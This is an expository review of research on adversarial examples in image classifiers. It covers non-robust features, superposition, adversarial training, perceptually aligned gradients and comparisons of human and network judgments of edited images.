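If Ilyas and colleagues are right, natural-image priors remove some patterns that the network uses to classify photographs. They conclude that an explanation of an ordinary network can't be both fully faithful and meaningful to people.

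### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that not every adversarial perturbation contains features of this kind. The method looks for a change that fools one network, f, while ten others trained on the same task keep giving the correct label. For a target label t and correct label y, it steps in the direction

−(∇J(f, x, t) + average of ∇J(fᵢ, x, y)),

where the average runs over the ten other networks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelled-data experiment on CIFAR-10, moving each label to the next class in the list.

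| | Ordinary projected gradient steps | Nakkiran's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the perturbed images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

These perturbations exploit a peculiarity of one network, and a new network trained on them learned mostly from the visible objects. But the second term in the formula also pushes each image towards its original class. It may add non-robust features of "dog" to a dog labelled "cat", which would help explain why the new network scored below chance on the true labels. Random labels would give a cleaner test, since neither the visible object nor any added features of its class would predict the label.

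Nakkiran also created vulnerability without any non-robust features in the data, at least in an intuitive sense. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with pixel values around −1 and 1 plus a little random noise. A simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when 10% of the labels were wrong and a network trained until it had memorized them, a change of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier.

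Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that non-robust features cause some adversarial vulnerability, and they pointed out that the perturbations networks learned nothing from were also the ones that didn't transfer. An easy first test is therefore to check whether a perturbation fools several separately trained networks. If it does, it may reflect a pattern in the data. Otherwise, it more likely reflects a quirk of one network.

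### How real are non-robust features?

These features may also be of little use outside ordinary classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested them in four kinds of training, including self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Robust features remained about as useful as natural ones. The non-robust features found by attacking ordinary classifiers were largely useless in self-supervised learning, and the paper describes them as shortcuts tied to one type of training.

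This matters less than the title suggests for someone studying an ordinary classifier, because a shortcut that only classifiers use can still explain what a classifier does. But it would be a mistake to assume that the pattern is a general property of dogs or that every network trained on the photographs uses it.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that a non-robust feature might respond to a small part of something visible and meaningful, such as a cat's whiskers, and be easy to change because the part is so small. To test this, they trained networks on perturbed images with random labels, so that the networks should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images built to contain only the features that a robust network uses.

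If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on nine ImageNet classes. They scored 21–23% and 24–31%. With fixed-rule labels, which should push accuracy below chance if the features are unrelated, they scored 11–14% and 22–24%. Springer and colleagues therefore have good evidence of some overlap, though the CIFAR-10 result with fixed-rule labels is only slightly above chance, and most of what these networks had learned didn't carry over.

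Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations fit this account. They also suggest that faint visible features may explain part of the relabelled-data result, because a new network could learn a cock's crest from thousands of perturbations even if nobody could see it in any one of them.

### Interference between features

Superposition is a possible explanation based on how a network stores features, whether or not they are robust. Suppose a layer has only two units and uses the directions (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for car, (−1, 0) for grass and (0, −1) for sky. A photograph contains a cat at strength 1 and sky at strength 0.4, and an edit can change each feature by at most 0.4.

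| Feature | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0.6 |
| Car | 0 | 0.4 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sky | 0.4 | 0 |
| Unit 1, read as cat | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2, read as car | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The edited image still contains more cat than car, but the layer's car reading is now twice its cat reading. If each feature had a separate unit, the cat reading would be 0.6 and the car reading 0.4, so the label would still be "cat". Half of the changes involve grass and sky, which are unrelated to either label. In a real network with thousands of features, a perturbation made of many such changes could easily look like noise.

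*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, August 2025) tested this with small networks that store up to 100 known features in 20 units. Increasing superposition by making the features rarer also made these networks more vulnerable. Training them on perturbed inputs to make them less vulnerable also reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction on ResNet18, a real image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another explanation, but a plausible one is that a robust network stops using many non-robust features, leaving fewer to reconstruct whether or not they are in superposition.

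They also counted active autoencoder features in an ordinary ResNet18. Projected gradient steps raised the average count in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if the perturbation excites many unrelated features. The one-step method raised it only to 128. Comparing the two methods only on images where both succeed would show whether the extra features are needed to fool the network.

A more precise prediction comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first released in October 2025. In a network with one encoding matrix W, the best small change for turning class j into class k is

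δ ∝ Wᵀ(w(k) − w(j)),

where w(k) and w(j) are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. Every input feature moves in proportion to how closely its direction matches this difference. In artificial tasks with three times as many classes as units, the perturbations from projected gradient steps had a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97 with the prediction. When there were as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation that left the true answer unchanged.

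The same account may explain why perturbations transfer. When input features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. Strong correlations between features made the networks arrange them in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98%. This could also explain how a new network learns from another network's perturbations, as in the relabelled-data experiment.

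Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class logits. A perturbation that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. The correlation between such side effects and those predicted from the class directions was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten.

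Part of this correlation follows from how logits are computed. If a perturbation moves the last layer's activations towards "car" and away from "truck", every other logit must change according to how its direction aligns with that movement. The correlation therefore shows where the side effects come from, but not that they were necessary to fool the network. The two-unit network also classified only 59% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-unit network.

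Without the narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 with the weakest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to 0.79 with the strongest. With the weakest weight decay, interference between class directions probably explains little about the side effects, though interference in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary.

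### How many directions a label covers

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network classifies as a cat with a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for "cat". To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

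They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Equal variance in four directions gives a score of 4. If one variance is 10 and the other three are 1, the score is only 13²/103 = 1.6.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For an ordinary classifier, the sampled images scored about 3,060, while real photographs of a class scored about 10. A second measure, based on the distances to each sample's two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the sampled images and about 20 for photographs. The gap is very large on both measures, though the paper's opening figure mixes them by comparing 3,060 with 20.

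A set that extends in more directions tends to be closer to any given point. For two random images with values between 0 and 1, each value adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, which comes to 512 for CIFAR-10. If a set extends freely in all but 12 of the 3,072 directions, only those 12 contribute, and the squared distance falls to about 2. Real sets have limited width, so the distance is larger. In a simulation with ellipsoids, it fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions grew. If the set of images that a network classifies as "cat" is this close to everything, a small edit can make the network classify almost any image as "cat".

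Salvatore and colleagues found that, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower scores resisted attacks better. Even the most robust networks scored about 250, far above the score for photographs. CLIP scored above 135,000 out of 150,528, and its score was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

However, these scores depend heavily on where the search starts. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction. If the network confidently classifies noise images as cats after only slight edits, the edited images will vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. Equally slight edits to photographs would give a much lower score. The score may therefore mostly measure how easily the network is fooled, which would make its link with robustness unsurprising.

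The comparison with people is also uneven, because the samples for the network include anything it accepts, while those for people include only existing photographs. People would also recognize cats in drawings, in odd colours or under heavy noise. Salvatore and colleagues show that networks accept an enormous variety of images that look like noise to people, but they haven't measured the full set of images that people would accept.

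### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The weighted-sum argument explains how tiny changes to many pixels add up, whatever pattern they follow. The non-robust features explanation is about which patterns in the training data help predict labels, while superposition is about how a network stores what it learns. Either could make the set of images with a given label extend in more directions, so the dimension results don't favour one over the other.

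Non-robust features and superposition can each cause vulnerability alone, at least in simple models. The artificial tasks show this for superposition. For non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose measurements are independent and follow bell curves. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first measurement has means of ±2 and a variance of 1, and the second has means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. The weights are then 2 and 40, so a typical positive example scores 2 × 2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8. Lowering both measurements by 0.2 reduces the score to −0.4 and changes the label, even though there is no superposition because the two measurements never share a unit.

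It is unclear how much each contributes in networks trained on photographs. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause, which goes well beyond what Ilyas and colleagues' account requires. Experiments could test this by varying the data and the amount of superposition separately.

For the data, Ilyas and colleagues have already made a filtered version of CIFAR-10. They rebuilt each photograph to match the activations of a robust network, which should remove most non-robust features. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much harder to fool than those trained on the originals. Comparing both datasets at two levels of superposition would give four cases:

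| Training data | Much superposition | Little superposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | Vulnerable on either explanation | Still vulnerable if non-robust features are the main cause |
| Filtered photographs | Still vulnerable if superposition is the main cause | Hard to fool on either explanation |

The networks would need similar accuracy and clean labels, since Nakkiran showed that memorizing wrong labels can also cause vulnerability. Filtering might reduce superposition by leaving fewer features to store, so the experimenters would have to measure superposition in all four cases.

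Gorton and Lewis point out that nobody yet knows how to control superposition throughout a real network. But Stevinson and colleagues' narrow layer controls it among the class directions, and the filtered CIFAR-10 images are public. Training networks with narrow and wide final layers on both versions would be a practical first test.

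## Using adversarially trained networks to get readable edits

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks look like noise partly because these networks use patterns that people can't see. One can train the network not to depend on such patterns, instead of constraining the image. Edits computed on the robust network often look like real objects, even without a natural-image prior. However, the robust network differs from the ordinary one and is usually less accurate.

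### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average cost low. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average of the worst cost within a perturbation budget:

min over θ of E[max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ)],

where J is the training cost, x is a training image with label y, and δ is any perturbation within the budget. Training alternates between the two problems:

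1. Hold the weights fixed and compute a damaging perturbation for each image in a small batch, usually with projected gradient steps.
2. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the cost on the perturbed images, using their correct labels.
3. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones may no longer be the most damaging.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used seven gradient steps per batch. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so one update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

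In the earlier example, the two measurements had means of ±2 and ±0.1, and the best ordinary classifier gave them weights of 2 and 40. If a perturbation can change each measurement by 0.2, the worst perturbation lowers the means for positive examples to 1.8 and −0.1. The second measurement then has the wrong sign on average, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero.

A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. The line between the two class averages runs along (2, 0.1). The ordinary gradient, (2, 40), is 84 degrees from this line, while the robust gradient is 3 degrees from it. Following the robust gradient therefore makes an example resemble the average member of the other class. Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar result for classes that follow bell curves when the budget limits the total length of the change.

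### Edits that look like the other class

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found something similar in real image networks. The input gradients of their robust networks followed the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They did not process the gradients beyond rescaling and clipping them for display.

Tsipras and colleagues also made perturbations far larger than those used in training. For ImageNet photographs, training limited perturbations to a length of 1, while these edits could reach 40. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, those lengths correspond to changes of about 0.7 and 26 brightness steps per colour value. The edited images often looked like members of another class when made using a robust network, and like noisy copies of the original when made using an ordinary one.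 So training against invisible changes also affected how the network responded to large, visible ones. The researchers described these experiments as only exploratory.

Engstrom and colleagues tried activation maximization without any of the usual methods for reducing noise. They chose units in the layer just before the logits and took 200 gradient steps, starting from noise or random photographs. They limited the change to a length of 1,000, but this had no effect because the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 388. On a robust ResNet-50, each unit produced a recognizable pattern that stayed the same across starting images. For the units they checked, the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which is better evidence than the optimized images alone.

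They then tried to recover an image from the activations R in that layer. Starting from one photograph, x₁, they looked for a change δ that minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where x₂ is an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the activations nearly matched those of x₂, but the image still looked like x₁. With a robust network, the image came to resemble x₂, even when x₂ showed a kind of object that was missing from the training data.

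Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same approach to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and turn sketches into realistic animals. To generate a picture, they drew a blurry starting image from a bell-curve distribution fitted to photographs of the class, then adjusted it in 60 steps towards the class label. They showed randomly selected results rather than hand-picked ones. The network that made the ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly, so a network can produce convincing pictures without being especially accurate.

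The two measures of image quality gave conflicting results. Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and with variety. The robust network scored 259 on ImageNet, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But the robust network's FID, for which lower is better, was 36.0, compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures work partly as adversarial examples that also affect the scoring classifier, which makes Inception Score a poor measure of realism here.

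The starting images also contain the class's typical colours and rough layout. If a generated lawn mower stands on something green, the green may come from the starting image. Starting from noise or an unrelated photograph gives better evidence about the network.

### Why the gradients are readable

A network can have readable gradients without being trained on adversarial images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. They trained the network on noisy photographs and averaged its gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step of an edit. Large edits again resembled the target class. With more noise, the edits tended to form a single coherent object rather than scattered parts.

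A common explanation is that adversarial training alters which small changes to an image the network is sensitive to. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, such as one with slightly darker fur, but most add static. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) proposed that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the set of natural images, and *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) made the idea more precise.

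They split the gradient into a part g₁ that points along the set of natural images and a part g₂ that points away from it. For a small random change u, the output changes by about ∇f·u. If each entry of u has variance σ², the average squared change is

σ²‖∇f‖² = σ²(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

The gradient ∇f is the sum of g₁, which points along the set of natural images, and g₂, which is perpendicular to it. To first order, random noise with variance σ² in every direction changes the network's output by a mean square of σ²‖∇f‖², of which σ²‖g₂‖² comes from the part of the noise that leaves the set of natural images. The ratio ‖g₂‖²/‖∇f‖² is therefore the share of the network's response to noise that comes from unnatural changes, and also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in unnatural directions. If g₁ has length 1 and g₂ has length 3, the ratio is 9/10, or 90%. If training shrinks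 g₂ to length 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and a step along the gradient mostly leads to other plausible images.

This result is close to a restatement, because it doesn't explain why training would shrink g₂. Srinivas and colleagues argue that g₂ is easier to remove than g₁. Suppose training adds a penalty λ‖∇f‖², which discourages sensitivity equally in every direction. The network needs some sensitivity along g₁ to tell photographs of different classes apart. It doesn't need sensitivity along g₂ to classify the training photographs, so reducing it doesn't lower accuracy.

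Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. They used an autoencoder to estimate which directions were natural and trained ResNet18 networks with several methods and strengths of robust training. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to unnatural changes than to natural ones. As the robust training got stronger, sensitivity to unnatural changes fell first, while sensitivity to natural ones stayed about the same. Beyond some point, sensitivity to natural changes also fell, and accuracy fell steeply along with it.

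To measure readability, Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model makes an image more probable. The similarity peaked at a moderate strength of robust training and then declined, so the most robust network isn't necessarily the best for making pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims that robust networks match human perception rest mostly on looking at visualizations, which makes this measurement useful. But the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and Srinivas and colleagues haven't rigorously proved that robust training must produce this effect.

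A plausible change, such as a different background behind a dog, can still be irrelevant to the label. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier covers only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. They then added the letter "A" to images of digits as a distraction. Relative to its sensitivity to noise on the digit, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than an ordinary network was. But if the background helps predict the label, even an ideal classifier's gradient can include it.

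*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reaches a related conclusion from the training objective. For small perturbation budgets and under some assumptions, a version of the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. This penalty is proportional to both the budget and the average difference between the network's gradient and the gradient of the true class probability, so robust training makes the two gradients more similar.

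### Whether readable gradients make a network robust

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse relationship. They trained networks on unperturbed images but added a penalty for each class c,

1 − cos(∇f(c), g(c)),

where ∇f(c) is the gradient of the network's output for class c and g(c) is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. In the simplest version, g(c) points from the image to the average training photograph of the class. In another, it comes from a diffusion model. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

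| Network | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, total length 0.5 | Under attack, 8/255 per value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients aligned with diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, length budget | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
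| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer | Gradients aligned with diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, length budget | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

Aligning the gradients clearly made the networks more robust, even though they never trained on perturbed images, but the gradients' readability may not be the reason. The direction towards a class average hardly changes between neighbouring images, so the penalty may also make the network's gradient vary less around each photograph, which could protect the network whether or not people can read the gradient. A stronger penalty made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust, which fits either explanation.

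In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of training in a classifier whose gradients correct pictures as a generative model produces them.

### The cost in accuracy

On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues measured 76.1% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.9% for a robust one. Under attack by perturbations with a total length of 3, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 35.2%, respectively.

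Newer robust networks are much better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four, all trained with a budget of 4/255 per value. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with the same budget.

| Robust network | Parameters | Ordinary images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
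| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so the 79.7% for Swin-L, a large vision transformer, is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way. It is higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy, but Swin-L is also a much larger and newer network. The cost of robustness is the difference from an ordinary Swin-L with otherwise similar training, which this table doesn't show. (Robust accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do, as the study's title makes clear.)

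Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues built a task with one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features that together predict it almost perfectly. A small perturbation can reverse all the weak features at once. They proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary examples gets at most 19% under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. The tradeoff may be less severe for real photographs.

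Training the network against smaller perturbations is a possible compromise. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier trained this way, which keeps high accuracy on ordinary images and still has gradients good enough for making pictures.

### The different-network objection

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their images are more faithful to the model because they are made without an image prior. This is true of the robust model, but they also describe robust training as a way to impose a human prior on the features a network learns. The prior therefore affects the weights instead of the image. As a result, a viewer can be more confident that a pattern came from the network, but less confident that an ordinarily trained network uses it.

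In the two-measurement example, each measurement supplied half of the ordinary classifier's score for a typical input. The robust classifier does not use the second measurement, so its edits would leave out half of the ordinary classifier's evidence.

Real networks differ considerably too. The ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.1% and the robust one 57.9%, so they must disagree on at least 18% of the test images. Even two robust networks can differ. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on horses and zebras with a limit on the perturbation's total length, its edits added or removed stripes. When they limited the change to each pixel value instead, the classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and its edits no longer turned zebras into plausible horses. If changing the kind of limit can change which features a network uses, it is risky to assume that an ordinary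 network uses the same features as a robust one.

The high Inception Score is also evidence of overlap. It came from an ordinary classifier, so images made with a robust network can produce confident responses in an ordinary one. But the score doesn't measure whether the label is the intended one, and faint patterns may contribute as much as the visible object. Earlier experiments by Springer and colleagues found that robust and non-robust features partly overlap.

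The objection therefore holds for direct claims about an ordinary network, but the robust network's edit can still suggest what to test. If the edit adds stripes to a horse, one can run the edited image through the ordinary network and check whether the "zebra" logit rises. Painting plain stripes on the original photograph would then help show whether the stripes themselves cause the rise.

### Changing the backward pass instead

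Getting readable edits from the ordinary network would be better. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, keep the network's weights and predictions unchanged but alter the signal sent back to the pixels. They cite an earlier study by Linse and others that changed the slopes used in the backward pass to make activation maximization easier.

In a layer that replaces negative values with zero, negative units block the backward signal completely and positive units let all of it through. A unit at −0.1 therefore blocks as much as one at −10, even though a slight change to the image could make the unit at −0.1 positive. Satkiewicz and colleagues use a gradual gate instead. If the gate follows the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, their usual setting, a unit at −0.1 lets 43% of the signal through, one at 0.1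 lets 57% through, and one at −2 blocks almost all of it. They also soften max pooling so that smaller values in each window receive some of the signal.

They justify softening the gates as an approximate average over slightly different images. Averaging a hard gate over small random changes in its input produces a gradual one, so using a gradual gate directly avoids running the network many times. The approximation assumes that units vary independently, which is less plausible in transformers. For PVT, a vision transformer, they leave the attention weights unsoftened and treat them as fixed during the backward pass.

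The edit follows this altered signal, recomputing it after each step. After ten steps towards "ostrich" on randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, necks, beaks and eyes appeared in pictures that contained no ostrich. Following the ordinary gradient usually produced noise. The softening rule contains only a few fixed settings and no photographs, so the information about what an ostrich looks like must come from the network's weights, perhaps with help from shapes in the original photograph.

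Satkiewicz and colleagues also compared the altered signal with the gradient in several explanation methods on ResNet50, VGG and PVT. The altered signal improved the score in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened it in seven and had an unclear effect in seven. One of the scores, infidelity, measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the network's output when the image changes. For repeated steps on ResNet50, infidelity fell from 29.5 to 5.4. This drop is better evidence of faithfulness than the pictures because infidelity compares the explanation with the unmodified network.

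Results on other measures were mixed, and the repeated edits often did worse on a test of whether explanations differ between classes. On ResNet50, the average similarity between explanations for the target and another class rose from 0.002 to 0.212. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because the classes share visual parts. Alternatively, the softened signal may strengthen edges and shapes that have little to do with the target.

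The altered signal also differs from the direction in which the logit rises fastest, so anyone using this method should run each edited image through the unmodified network to check that the target logit rises, and compare the increase with that from an equally large edit for another class. Even an edit that passes these checks may show only the readable part of what the network uses. Ordinary perturbations still fool the network, so it still responds to the patterns behind them.

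### When to use a robust network

A robust network is the right one to study if people will use that network. It can also help in studying a dataset, because its edits may show which visible patterns predict a label, such as the blue sky behind horses. Here it is worth training at least two robust networks with different kinds of budget, since a pattern that appears with only one may reflect the training more than the photographs. A moderate budget is a better starting point than the largest available, because robust training that is too strong can reduce both accuracy and readability.

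Anyone trying to explain a particular mistake by an ordinary network should study that network rather than a robust one. This is even more important when studying why faint perturbations fool it, because adversarial training discourages the features involved. A robust network is also a poor substitute for studying individual channels, because separately trained networks develop their own. Channel 143 in one may be unrelated to channel 143 in the other.

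For a class logit in an ordinary network, the softened backward pass is worth trying first. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave units inside the network to future work, so a constraint such as MACO's fixed wave strengths is a safer choice for those units.

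## Comparing human and network responses to edited images

Edits made with robust networks often look right to the researchers who make them, which suggests that these networks and people use some of the same visual features. To measure the overlap, researchers show the same edited images to people and networks and count how often their answers match. The result depends heavily on how researchers make the images and which labels people can choose from.

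### Confident labels for unrecognizable images

The most extreme mismatches involve images that a network labels with near certainty although people see no object in them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images by artificial evolution. Their program altered an image at random, ran it through AlexNet, and kept the altered image for any label whose probability was higher than for all earlier images. In one experiment, the program altered individual pixels and produced images resembling television static. In another, it altered a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

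After 5,000 generations, the patterns had a median probability of 88.1% across the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Static was harder to evolve, with a median of 21.6% after 20,000 generations, but it reached at least 99% for 45 labels. Gradient ascent, the method behind most of the images described so far, also produced mostly unrecognizable pictures that reached 99.99%.

Many of the patterns shared features with the object named by the label. The "baseball" image, for example, had red stitching on a white background. The search could succeed with only the features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 classes, so the rest of the ball was unnecessary.

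Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the high confidence arises because a classifier learns where to divide the space of images, but not how far the photographs in each class extend. Suppose there are only two labels, and a typical photograph of a cat has a "cat" logit 3 higher than its "car" logit. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95.3%. An image twice as far from the dividing line might have a difference of 6 and a probability of 99.8%, even if it looks unlike any photograph. An image can therefore get a probability near 100% for "cat" without resembling a cat, because the probability depends only on how much higher the "cat" logit is than the other.

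Retraining on these images made an ImageNet network harder to fool, but 15 rounds of it made no difference for handwritten digits. When Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of the images to ImageNet under a new label, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing style.

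The earlier measurements of how many directions a label covers showed that more recent networks also give confident labels to images that look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that, in the most robust of these networks, some generated images began to look like the right object, but only for the classes whose images varied in the fewest directions.

### Guessing the network's label

People may be able to work out which label a network gave an image, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the evolved patterns and asked them to guess the network's label. Choosing between that label and a random one from the same set, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance with evolved static, altered digits, photographs with a small visible patch of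 noise, and 3D objects with altered textures.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who scored above chance, which was over 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which people matched the network, which gives a very different impression.

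| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with every label in the set | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
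| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses at random gets one match on average, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues point out that, by this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the network. In the real experiment, no participant matched the network on even half of the images.

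Agreement also depends on which labels people can choose from. Suppose a person can tell only that a pattern is orange and curved, and this description fits five of the 48 labels, including the network's. Choosing from all 48, the person picks the network's label 20% of the time. Choosing between the network's label and one other picked at random, the person picks the network's about 96% of the time, because the other label usually doesn't fit the description.

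Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing alternatives that fitted the image. One pattern that the network labelled "volcano" contained a glowing orange curve, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. Across ten such images, people's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% for guessing. The researchers picked these alternatives to be difficult, which partly explains the low score. But the network had the same alternatives available and still gave its own label a probability above 99%.

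They also made new static by gradient ascent on AlexNet and ResNet-18. People scored at chance on these images overall, and did not score significantly above chance on any single image. Another experiment used images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two random networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were difficult. A pattern that transfers between networks may therefore mean nothing to people.

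Zhou and Firestone are right that some of these images contain clues to the network's label. They also draw a useful distinction between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their participants mostly seem to have noticed resemblances of this kind, whereas a classifier can indicate a resemblance only by giving the label.

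### Small perturbations and human choices

A faint perturbation leaves the original object obvious, so people will name that object, and a naming test could easily miss a weak influence. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In their most convincing experiment, one copy of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants judged which copy looked more like a cat, and others judged which looked more like a truck.

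People's answers leaned in the predicted direction, even though the question sounds absurd. Simple differences in sharpness or noise can't explain this, because people chose differently from the same pair when the question changed. The effect appeared even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The effect on people was very small, however. At two steps, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.18, meaning that people's average score was 0.18 standard deviations of their scores above 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 57% of people would score above 50%. Across perturbations of two to 16 steps, people probably beat chance by an average of five to seven percentage points.

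When participants named the object in a single altered photograph, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbations slightly influenced which copy participants judged more cat-like, but not what they thought the photograph showed.

In an earlier experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues briefly showed people photographs with changes of up to 32 steps. People's error rate was roughly four to nine percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was upside down. This is weaker evidence of a shared response, because a perturbation that lines up with the photograph may also hide important details. With unlimited time, people still made slightly more errors. For one pair of classes, the rate was 13.5% compared with 8.9%.

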